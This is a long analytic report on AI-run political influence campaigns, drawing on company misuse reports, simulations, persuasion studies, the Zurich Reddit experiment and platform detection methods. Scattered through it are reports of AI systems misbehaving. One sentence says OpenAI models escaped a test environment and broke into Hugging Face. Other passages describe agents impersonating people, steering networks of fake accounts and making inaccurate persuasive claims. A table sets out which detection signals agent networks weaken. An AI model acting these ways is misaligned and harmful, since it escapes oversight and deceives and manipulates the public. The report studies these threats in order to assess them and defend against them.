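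A second approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. CTC at West Point distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its guardrails, which affect how much it will give. Refusal training changes only the guardrails. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous could give much less help with that, even after someone removed its guardrails. This makes filtering attractive for biology and perhaps for hacking, though an operator could later train the model on the missing material. Filtering would hardly work against influence operations, because they rely on writing like an ordinary person and using websites, and a model without those skills would be useless to everyone else.

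The third position is to leave the models alone and defend the places where people misuse them. Uren opposes an outright ban partly because open-weight models also help defenders. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It finished in hours instead of the usual days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

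This position is the most convincing of the three for influence operations. Capable models are already on many people's computers, but a fake account still needs a social media site that lets it stay. Only about 1,000 of IntelEye's 10,000 purchased accounts worked, so the campaign was limited more by accounts than by access to a model. The approach has a serious drawback, because a social media company usually can't act until the accounts exist, and by then people may already have seen the posts.

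## How far AI runs other campaigns, and whether these were the first

When an operator runs agents on a downloaded model, outsiders can inspect little of the operation. Investigators' findings from other campaigns are therefore the best guide to how much work operators hand over to AI. AI companies, social media companies and researchers who study large numbers of accounts publish such findings, but they see different parts of an operation.

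| | AI companies | Social media companies | Studies of many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Requests to their own models, and the answers | Accounts, devices, connections and posts on their own sites | Public posts and profiles, often on a single site |
| What they miss | Downloaded models, other companies' models and most of what happens after publication | Usually, which model wrote a post and whether a person approved it | Who runs an account, and with what software |
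| What they publish | Their most notable cases | Networks they have removed and decided to describe | Totals for all accounts that fit a definition |

None of them can reliably tell whether a person read a comment before it was posted. AI companies come closest, because users sometimes describe their procedures to the model.

### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic published its misuse report on September 10, 2026, eight days before the Times article. The company chose cases that were notable or new, so the nine influence operations in the report are probably more advanced than most misuse of Claude. None of the nine involved someone handing a whole campaign to Claude, and Anthropic would very likely have included such a case if it had caught one.

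Several of the operators used Claude to strengthen organizations that already existed. People working for Russian state media used it as a sub-editor, while professional editors ran the rest of the newsroom. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator supplied the topics and talking points for a radio station and had Claude turn them into scripts and posts. This operation was far from autonomous. It had employees, and the operator used Claude to draft contracts requiring them to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and to recommend which of them to fire.

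Operators seem to give fewer instructions than they used to. One operator, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, kept a "doctrine" file that gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. Files like this let different people produce consistent material without explaining the campaign each time, or even knowing one another. But people wrote the files, so the model was still following their decisions.

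The French and Bangladeshi operations came closest to mass production. LKM Company, the French advertising agency, registered the domains for its roughly 70 invented news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. It asked Claude for articles in a fixed format, with an exact length and three or four links to other pages, which allowed software to publish them automatically. Some articles were original, while others were real journalists' stories rewritten with a new political slant. The agency sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite slants for different audiences. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic took as a sign of coordination.

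People at the agency built the sites and chose the countries and political positions, presumably to suit clients, though Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the work. More than 250 fake accounts on X also commented on the articles, but Anthropic doesn't report what ran those accounts. The agency used Claude mainly to write and rewrite articles, so the comments may have come from scripts, another model or people.

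One person in Gaibandha District ran the Bangladeshi operation to help the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator's program, "fake_news_3.py", produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts, in about 100 batches. The operator aimed the material at rural viewers with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake."

This operator chose the party, the audience and the kind of story, and kept replacing Claude accounts. Someone or something had to take the picture prompts to another model, because Claude could not generate images. As far as Anthropic reports, nothing in the system read viewers' comments or adjusted later stories to them. The upload script scheduled videos a month ahead, which does not suit an agent that is supposed to react to events.

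Most of the content in Anthropic's nine cases drew little or no response from real people, in several cases because the company intervened before the operators could build an audience. The content that reached the most real people went out through state media, including radio and television. The Central African operation received the report's highest rating on the Breakout Scale, Category Four, because a radio station broadcast its content daily and local news outlets carried it. The Bangladeshi operation was rated Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience. In these cases, then, extensive automation did not bring a large audience.

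The two operations that OpenAI exposed in October were similar. The Russian operators appear to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also ran a fake research center in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the center's published material came from local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media reached more people than campaigns built on fake accounts, according to NPR. That gives operators a reason to keep paying people, since editors more easily trust a freelancer or employee with a real identity.

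These reports can't rule out more autonomous campaigns on other models.

### "Per unit of output"

Social media companies can find fake accounts whichever AI model their operators use. Meta identified AI in every network it described in August 2026, and wrote that AI content had gone from an occasional tactic to a nearly standard one. Axios broadened the claim to virtually every influence network that Meta disrupts. Either claim shows how common AI is but not how much of a network's work it does, because a network counts even if it used AI only to generate one profile photo.

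Meta describes three trends. The first is "full-stack synthetic personas", invented people with matching AI-generated photos, videos, biographies and research articles. Its example is the Russian network behind the International Burke Institute, whose fake analysts and journalists spoke to the camera in Instagram videos. The network spent about $6,400 on ads, but its pages had only about 200 followers, and its Instagram accounts had about the same number.

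The second trend is software that creates and distributes AI content automatically, as in the Israeli influence-for-hire network. The third is the spread of AI-generated video. A Russian campaign aimed at Armenia made videos in which the invented people looked like their profile photos, which used to take a lot of manual work.

All three reduce the work of building personas, writing and posting. Meta also mentions "fully automated" pipelines, but the phrase refers to content production, which a company can automate while people still choose the target and manage the accounts.

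The same distinction matters for Meta's phrase "minimal human intervention per unit of output", which The Jerusalem Post quoted without its last four words. If five people each worked 40 hours a week and together wrote 2,000 comments by hand in that time, each comment would take six minutes of human work. If they worked the same hours with an automated system and produced 200,000 comments, each would take 3.6 seconds. Human intervention per comment would fall by 99%, but the total amount of human work would stay the same.

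Anadolu's Turkish article also mentions minimal human intervention without that qualification, but attributes the phrase to US officials and security researchers, who may have said exactly that. A reader of both this article and the Post's could easily conclude that Meta and the officials had independently found campaigns that needed hardly any people, when Meta had made a narrower point about productivity.

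People still did much of the work in Meta's other cases. The network with the most followers on its Facebook pages, about 184,200, used foreign freelancers who were probably working for Russians. They bought some of their fake profiles from account farms, spent about $21,400 on ads, and attracted an audience with patriotic advertisements before introducing political content. The ads may explain much of the network's following, but it still built an audience with methods that don't require AI agents. The Burke Institute's elaborate personas, by comparison, attracted almost nobody.

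### Thousands of accounts on X

Company reports describe operations that someone caught and chose to publicize. A study of many accounts can show whether AI has also changed ordinary campaigns. Two Six Technologies compared X accounts that shared pro-Russia or pro-China content in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It counted accounts that declared no link to either government and that either posted automatically or appeared to misrepresent who ran them. The researchers identified these accounts by combining their own judgment with machine-learning models.

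The accounts cut their posts by half over the period, which suggests that operators did not use AI mainly to produce more. The length of original posts did not change significantly. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase.

Other habits did change:

- The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China accounts.
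- Pro-Russia accounts went from a median of two languages to six, probably with the help of AI translation.
- Accounts in both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person does when sleeping.

DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. The Russian and Chinese accounts on X seem to have used it mainly to improve quality, but it did not help most of them much. A typical account got one engagement, such as a like or share, for every 3 to 50 posts. Around 15 pro-Russia accounts a year did better, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 engagements per post, though some of those engagements came from other fake accounts.

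Two Six Technologies concludes that operators were not widely using agents to create accounts, either because they lacked the skills or because X's defenses were good enough. Operators instead reused old accounts for new campaigns. This is the best available evidence against a general shift to agents that open their own accounts. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents ran the accounts afterwards, because handing old accounts to an agent doesn't change the number of accounts. IntelEye did something similar when it bought accounts and gave its agents control of them.

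The slower posting is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean that people were taking more care, or that operators had told their software to behave more like people, for example by posting twice a day and staying silent at night.

The detection method also had an average precision of 86%, so about 14 of every 100 accounts it flagged were flagged wrongly. Its average recall was 83%, so it missed about 17 of every 100 accounts it should have flagged. These errors nearly cancel out when the method is used to estimate the total number of accounts. Of 10,000 flagged accounts, 8,600 would be correct, and if those were 83% of the real number, the real number would be about 10,400. But researchers can normally measure recall only on inauthentic accounts they already know about, so the 83% figure is a poor guide to how many agents avoid detection altogether.

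The study also leaves out most of the activity in the Times article. It covers only content on X that favors Russia or China, which excludes the Iranian and Israeli campaigns. It also excludes accounts that exist to spread a single story and "deep cover" accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia or China. If the Chinese campaign consisted of invented Americans arguing about American politics, the study would have missed it. Its results therefore show that agents had not transformed the usual Russian and Chinese activity on X, but not whether a few operators were already experimenting with them.

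### Testing the claim to be first

The Express Tribune calls the campaigns "novel" in its headline, and The Jerusalem Post calls them "first-of-their-kind". Whether they were the first depends on which earlier campaigns count as comparable. The officials' broadest claim is that agents handled every stage. By that strict standard, an earlier campaign would count only if people set the aim and a model then chose how to get accounts, build personas, write, post and reply, coordinate, and measure results. A script that follows a fixed routine would not count, nor would a model that needs a person to approve each post.

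The most important earlier case appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, published in April 2025. It describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views. Claude helped keep the personas consistent, wrote replies in suitable languages, wrote prompts for image generators, and evaluated the resulting pictures.

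The case was new because Claude also decided what the accounts did. When an account came across another user's post, Claude chose whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore it, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. This is very close to how an AI agent works. A simple script could have made every account like every post with a certain hashtag, but it could not have judged whether an argument suited a particular persona.

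The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the operator cared more about steady, long-term contact than a large audience. Anthropic described such uses of its models as semi-autonomous. It did not report who opened the accounts or measured the results, so the case doesn't pass the strict test. But it shows that a model was making tactical decisions for a network of fake accounts about 17 months before the Times article.

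The table compares this case with the best-documented later ones. "AI" means a model made most of the choices, "script" means software followed a routine, and "mixed" means people and a model shared the work. A dash means no published account makes clear who or what did the work.

| Operation | Planning | Accounts | Personas | Writing | Posting and replying | Coordinating | Measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
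| 2025 influence service | People | – | Mixed | AI | AI | AI | – |
| French agency | People | People | – | AI | Script (articles) | Probably script | – |
| Bangladeshi operator | People | – | – | AI | Script | Script | – |
| People's Mojahedin | People | – | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | – |
| Israeli network in Meta's report | People | – | People | AI (comments) | Script | Script | – |
| IntelEye | People | People | – | AI | AI | – | – |
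| The officials' general description | – | AI | – | AI | AI | AI | – |

The People's Mojahedin operation is the hardest to classify. Anthropic writes that the network relied on Claude to support all phases of its work, which is a weaker claim than saying Claude ran them. The agent that impersonated an activist on Telegram first read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. In its conversations there, it was more independent than anything else in Anthropic's nine cases, but a committee approved content elsewhere in the operation. An automated system coordinated the posting schedules of networks of Instagram accounts. The Malaysian election platform also covered nearly every stage of a campaign, but it used custom software that people had built with Claude.

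No operation in the table, including those in the Times article, passes the strict test. Nobody has published evidence of a model doing the measuring. Agents obtain the accounts only in the officials' general description, and this is the main difference from the 2025 service. It is the most novel part of the claim but has the least evidence. The only operator who has described a campaign in the article bought its accounts, and Two Six Technologies found no wide use of agents to create accounts on X.

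There is also a technical reason for doubt. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes tests in which Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release in spring 2026, to run influence campaigns in two scenarios. The finished model refused from the start. Anthropic still judged the model more capable than earlier ones, but found that it needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage personas and networks, or coordinate content delivery, by itself. Outside evaluators agreed. The open-weight models available at the time were generally weaker, so it would be surprising if one had run an effective campaign from beginning to end.

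But the campaigns may not have been effective. Anthropic was testing whether a model could do the work well, but an agent can also do it badly, by opening accounts that soon get banned or writing comments that nobody answers. The security researchers in the Times article called the campaigns primitive, and IntelEye's comments reportedly achieved little. Agents may well have handled most stages badly, or adequately but with more human help than the officials noticed, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

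The claim that these campaigns were the "first of their kind" is wrong if it means they were the first to use fake accounts whose actions a model chose, because the 2025 service came earlier. Nobody has shown that they were the first with agents at every stage. Adelson's "fully autonomous" is an even stronger claim, and it conflicts with what IntelEye said about buying its accounts.

The Express Tribune's more careful wording, "among the first known cases", is easier to defend. It covers only agents powered by Chinese models, so the 2025 service, which used Claude, doesn't contradict it. GoLaxy's documents describe a similar system that used DeepSeek, but nobody has matched that system to an observed campaign. The claim that agents handled nearly the whole process still depends on the unnamed officials. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that IntelEye's campaign is among the first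 publicly known in which agents using a Chinese open-weight model controlled fake accounts.

The first campaign of this kind may have happened well before anyone reported one, because disclosure can take a long time. Anthropic saw signs of coordination among the French agency's sites in September 2025 and described them publicly a year later. An operation run on a downloaded model could stay hidden for longer.

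## Experiments on coordinated agents and political persuasion

Investigators of real campaigns can rarely see who or what made each decision, or what the audience thought afterwards. Experimenters can see both, because they build the agents or recruit the audience themselves. Their experiments test whether agents can coordinate without people, whether AI-written text changes minds, and whether a fake crowd changes what people think others believe. A positive result on one of these questions implies little about the others, since agents could coordinate perfectly without persuading anyone.

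### Agents that organize themselves

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small imitation of X with 50 accounts, all run by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a new hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 sympathized with the campaign and half opposed it. Over 50 rounds, every agent saw a feed of recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share, follow others or stay silent.

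The researchers varied how much information the campaign agents had. In one version, the agents were told only the goal. In another, they were also told which accounts were their teammates. In the third, the agents also reviewed figures on their recent posts and proposed tactics every five rounds. A separate agent ranked the proposals and sent the top five back to the group.

| | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Regular strategy sessions |
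|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of their posts, from 0 to 1 (ordinary users: about 0.62) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per campaign post by ordinary users | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

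The most striking result is in the left-hand column, where 82% of the agents' re-shares went to teammates even though the agents didn't know who their teammates were. If they had re-shared other accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%. They probably recognized the hashtag and the message.

Some of the jump to 96% may come from the agents following instructions rather than organizing spontaneously. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but they also write in their appendix that the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination".

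Nobody has shown a model measuring the results of a real campaign. In the simulation's strategy sessions, software compiled the engagement figures, and the agents used them to choose tactics such as boosting posts that were already popular. So a model can do a simple version of this job when given clean data. The sessions brought more re-shares from ordinary users but no more comments, and the audience did not become more diverse.

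In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a much larger campaign, with 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 "operators", again all played by a language model. A manager agent guided the operators through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. For each of two scenarios, the team ran 13 simulations with the operators and 13 matching ones without them, then compared how far the civilians' beliefs moved. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

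Those shifts come from a formula. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model rates how persuasive it is. The software multiplies the rating by the civilian's trust in the source, the rater's confidence and several other numbers, then raises or lowers the civilian's belief score by the product. Olejnik and colleagues say the results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. The simulation shows that agents can carry out the steps of a long campaign, although a fixed program decided when each phase could begin and end.

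Most differences between these models and real platforms favor the simulated campaigns. Orlando's agents started with working accounts and nobody banned them, whereas about 9,000 of IntelEye's 10,000 purchased accounts did not work. Half of each simulated feed came from randomly chosen strangers, so even an unpopular account got some exposure. The audience was also a copy of the model that wrote the propaganda, and may have been unusually receptive to its own style.

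Few simulations come with evidence that their simulated users behave like people. *TeleTwin* (2026), which presents a simulation of Telegram, notes that the case study for Y Social, an earlier platform simulator, produced plausible discussion threads but did not compare them with real data from the platform it imitated. Until researchers routinely make such comparisons, simulations are better evidence of how agents treat one another than of how people respond to agents.

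### Conversations that change minds

Studies of real people provide a lot of evidence on persuasion. Two large ones appeared in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, both with the psychologist David Rand as a senior author.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to three to five rounds of conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

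About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. If that proportion held for the likely Trump voters, the 3.9-point effect would have shrunk to 1.3 points. That is a small change in one person, but it could matter in a close election if a campaign held such conversations with a large share of voters.

The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a 51% improvement would turn a shift of 6 points into one of about 9. Model size mattered less. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 percentage points, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai,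 2025), a commentary on both studies.

This matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train it further. An operator could make up for a model's smaller size by training it to persuade, though no published evidence shows that the operators in the Times article did so.

The persuasive models relied on facts or claims that looked like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the *Nature* study, chatbots spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful, and Vargiu and Nai note that accuracy was a particular problem when the chatbots supported right-wing positions. The operator of a covert campaign has much less reason than an ordinary company to give up some persuasiveness to avoid false claims. Checking individual claims would also miss some misleading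 arguments. Rand told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

The later paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. It compared AI with randomly recruited people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Using AI may therefore make an influence operation that relies on long written exchanges more persuasive, as well as reduce its wage costs.

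### A conversation and a passing comment

The campaigns in the Times article mostly used memes and short comments. A comment has little room for the dense factual argument that worked best in the experiments. Participants in a persuasion experiment agree to spend several minutes on one political subject, so the chatbot has their full attention and can answer each objection with more facts. An Instagram user may look at a comment for two seconds, and the writer usually never learns why it failed to convince.

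Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put them on their guard. A chatbot that passes for a fellow citizen could therefore be more persuasive than these results suggest. It could also be less persuasive, since people may trust a chatbot's command of facts more than a stranger's. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

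The closest match among the known operations is the People's Mojahedin agent that impersonated an activist in Telegram conversations. The 3.9-point figure is a poor estimate for agents that scatter comments under popular posts, and is probably much too high.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who did not know about the test. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post opinions for others to argue against. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds, which gives researchers a public measure of persuasion.

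Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some accounts claimed identities that gave their arguments authority, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model estimated the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the first model could tailor its argument. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters.

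The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that nobody had agreed to take part. People had discussed painful experiences with accounts whose experiences were invented. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level."

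The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the test impossible and that they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The defense is partly valid, because the main weakness of the laboratory studies is that participants know they are being studied. But it doesn't justify the invented trauma, since the researchers could have tested whether AI arguments earn deltas without having the AI claim to be a rape survivor. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving anyone on the forum, by using a downloaded copy of its posts. IntelEye's test during an election had a similar fault.

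The result also has limits as evidence about influence operations. People on r/changemyview ask strangers to change their minds and read the replies closely, which few people do when they see a meme. Some may award a delta as a courtesy for a good argument, and nobody measured whether the new opinions lasted. A researcher approved each comment, so the experiment does not show that agents can work alone. It is still the best indication that AI comments can persuade people who think they are talking to another person.

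### The argument about AI swarms

In the persuasion experiments, one chatbot at a time makes a case. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, worry more about what many agents could do together. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms. Their central argument has five steps:

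1. AI agents can form such a swarm.
2. Its members can pass for independent people.
3. By posting and liking in many communities, they can make an opinion look widely held.
4. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, more than to evidence.
5. A swarm can therefore shift public opinion, which can harm democracy.

According to the article, the harms are most likely where platforms reward coordinated messages and do little to establish where content comes from.

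Researchers have partly tested whether a swarm is possible. Orlando's agents coordinated in a simulation, and the commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 used a model to direct fake accounts on real platforms, but neither had all five features of a swarm. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could not effectively manage networks of personas by itself, which is evidence that a swarm with little oversight was still difficult to run in the spring of 2026.

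The claim that swarm members can pass for independent people has mixed support. Single posts are often convincing, but Orlando's campaign agents as a group wrote posts far more alike than those of ordinary users, and the posts were slightly more similar in the versions with more coordination. The researchers had not told the agents to hide their connection, so a careful operator might disguise it better. An experiment could tell only one of two groups of agents to vary their style, then compare how well each group kept to the campaign's message.

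Experiments on people provide good evidence that fake approval affects behavior. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) cites two older experiments on popularity signals. In one, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake upvote, and those comments ended up with scores about 25% higher than untreated ones. This supports the idea that fake likes attract real ones. It only indirectly supports the idea that they create an illusion of majority opinion, because someone can upvote a comment without concluding that most of the country agrees with it.

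The argument's most doubtful step is its claim that peer pressure sways people more than evidence does. Social influence on opinions is well established, but in the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg's chatbots persuaded people with information and without any crowd. Those experiments didn't test evidence against peer pressure, so they don't refute the argument, but they do mean that peer pressure need not always be stronger.

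Usman and Williamson tested directly whether several accounts persuade better than one, though only on AI agents. In each of their 448 trials, 12 ordinary agents spent six rounds on a simulated platform discussing questions such as whether AI content needs a label. In the trials with a hostile campaign, the agents saw one campaign post in each round after the first. A single account made all the campaign posts in some trials and four accounts took turns in others, so the agents saw the same number of campaign posts either way.

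Four accounts were no more persuasive than one. On a scale from −3 to +3, they moved opinion 0.057 points further among the four smaller models and 0.040 points less among the three larger ones, and both differences were small enough to be chance. Agents that saw one another's posts ranked by likes did begin to use slightly more similar words than agents that saw no posts.

This is a useful warning against attributing a campaign's success to its number of accounts when the cause may be that more people saw its posts. But it is a weak test of fake consensus, because an agent never saw two campaign posts in the same round. The *IO Factory* simulation doesn't test the effect of fake consensus, because its formula for changing beliefs has no term for how many accounts seem to agree.

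A better test would show human volunteers the same arguments on a mock platform, sometimes from one account and sometimes from many AI personas. It would then ask them separately what they think and what they believe most other people think. If only their beliefs about other people changed, the personas would have created an illusion of consensus without yet persuading anyone.

The best-known real case is evidence against the conclusion that swarms can shift public opinion. During the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this case and attribute the campaign's weak results partly to the cost and slowness of human staff. Agents would reduce both, but they would not automatically reach the other 99% of users. If they wrote for the same small audience,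 most of the extra posts would go to people who had already seen many.

Some of the article's other warnings don't depend on fake consensus. The most immediate danger is harassment, because agents would need to target only one person to drive a politician or dissident out of public life. Agents could also fill the web with articles meant to be collected as training data, so that future AI models repeat their claims. Some operators may even benefit from being exposed, because people who think bots are everywhere may stop trusting real users.

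### Better production and more influence

DiResta distinguishes between how much AI improves foreign propaganda and whether that propaganda influences public opinion, which remains uncertain.

The distinction fits the evidence from real operations, such as the Burke Institute and the Russian and Chinese accounts on X, most of which improved their output without gaining much of an audience. In an October 2025 talk summarized in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro similarly argued that people often overstate the impact of online campaigns, and that there was little evidence of major effects or of language models amplifying propaganda. The talk predates the campaigns in the Times article, and evidence is lacking partly because few studies measure effects. Even so, anyone who infers influence from better production needs evidence that one led to the other.

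The strongest reply to DiResta is that propaganda can work without changing anyone's mind. In the podcast interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University argue that Russian campaigns now mostly try to change what people talk about. They were not answering DiResta, but their research offers a way to measure an effect that opinion polls would miss.

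The researchers followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from the Russian campaign Storm-1516. The stories accused Zelenskyy or his wife of buying luxuries such as a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count the posts on X that did so afterwards. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy there. Linvill adds that politicians may react to what they think the public believes, even if the public doesn't believe it.

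Eight percent is a large share for a fabricated story, but the word count includes people who are mocking or debunking it. The average for everything Storm-1516 produced may also be lower, because the 11 stories were well documented and researchers are less likely to study stories that nobody repeats.

The reply does show that unchanged opinions don't prove a campaign failed, but it gives less support to the idea that agents will make campaigns more influential. Storm-1516 spread its stories through influencers who could place them in communities that were ready to believe them. Most of the AI-assisted campaigns lacked that kind of distribution. To match it, a network of agents would have to build its own following, or its operators would have to pay the same influencers.

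## How platforms detect agent-run accounts, and what they did

A network of agents can build a following only if its accounts stay online long enough for people to find them, which depends largely on the social media companies. Meta wrote in August 2026 that behavioral detection remains effective against influence operations that use AI. A month later, Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the Times that agents "have an ability to blend in", as The Jerusalem Post reported.

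### What gives a network away

A single fake account can look ordinary, so investigators usually find networks by looking across many accounts for traits that unrelated people would be unlikely to share. Platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns and devices. Outside researchers can't, as DiResta (2026) points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, but they can follow an operation from one site to another.

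Shared devices are one of the clearest clues. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated pictures to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts claimed to be in many countries, but a disproportionate number of them were run from a few devices.

Platforms can detect suspicious accounts from their registration details before the accounts become active. Meta found the roughly 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan partly through their names, which software seems to have generated without regard for how Hindi works. One was the equivalent of "SSSSS KKKKK". The accounts were also created in bursts, and their sign-up data differed from those of ordinary new users.

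Once a campaign starts, the timing of its activity can help platforms detect it. In the network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, different accounts posted identical stories in very quick succession. A Russian network aimed at Hungary's election set up some of its pages months in advance, then renamed them all at once just before the campaign.

Investigators also look at which accounts interact with each other. Bots tend to form dense clusters that are statistically different from the looser networks of real people, according to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026). The Israeli network's "Mother-Child" method would tend to create this pattern, because many minor accounts existed mainly to comment on a few important ones.

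Some cases begin with a tip from another organization. Meta found the network behind the International Burke Institute after OpenAI shared information about it. In a fraud case, email addresses from an American center that fights scams against older people led Meta to more than 2,000 accounts. Tips from ordinary users are less dependable. Nextgov's *Inside America's next information war* (2025) reports that social media companies largely rely on users to report fake accounts, but Meta notes that people often take a scammer's first post for ordinary junk and don't report it. Users would have even less reason to report a good political meme from a fake American account.

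### What agents change

Language models have made it harder to detect agent-run accounts from the text of their posts, which was never the strongest method. Older bot farms repeated themselves, which helped researchers and companies spot them. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has reduced this advantage. It cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases evaluated.

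Even a perfect test for AI-written text would not reliably identify agent-run accounts. It would flag the many people who use AI to translate or polish their own posts, and it would miss an agent that reposts memes made by people. Comparing posts across many accounts is more promising, because the campaign agents in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues wrote unusually similar posts.

The other signals are affected to different degrees.

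| Signal | What investigators look for | What agents probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a single post | Clumsy or machine-like writing | Weaken it most |
| Text across accounts | The same wording or message | Weaken it, but a shared message remains |
| Timing | Accounts that act in unison or never rest | Weaken it, because agents need no fixed schedule |
| Interaction | Accounts that mostly support one another | Weaken it somewhat, because agents can also talk to strangers |
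| Registration | Bursts of sign-ups, unnatural details | Little, because someone or something still has to open the accounts |
| Infrastructure | Many accounts on few devices or connections | Little, because agents need computers and connections too |
| Tips from AI companies | Users who plan or write a campaign with a hosted model | Nothing if the model is hosted; an open-weight model removes the signal |

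These are mostly inferences from how agents work, since nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same campaign with and without agents. But Meta's cases support the row on infrastructure. Meta found the Iranian network aimed at Africa even though it used proxies and clean devices to keep its accounts separate.

None of these signals shows whether a person or a model chose what an account did, so a company can remove a network without learning that agents ran it.

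### Whether detection still works

Meta supports its claim by citing the networks it found with such signals. That evidence is biased because the report includes only networks that Meta caught. If Meta had found nine networks, it could have made the same claim whether ten or a hundred had been active.

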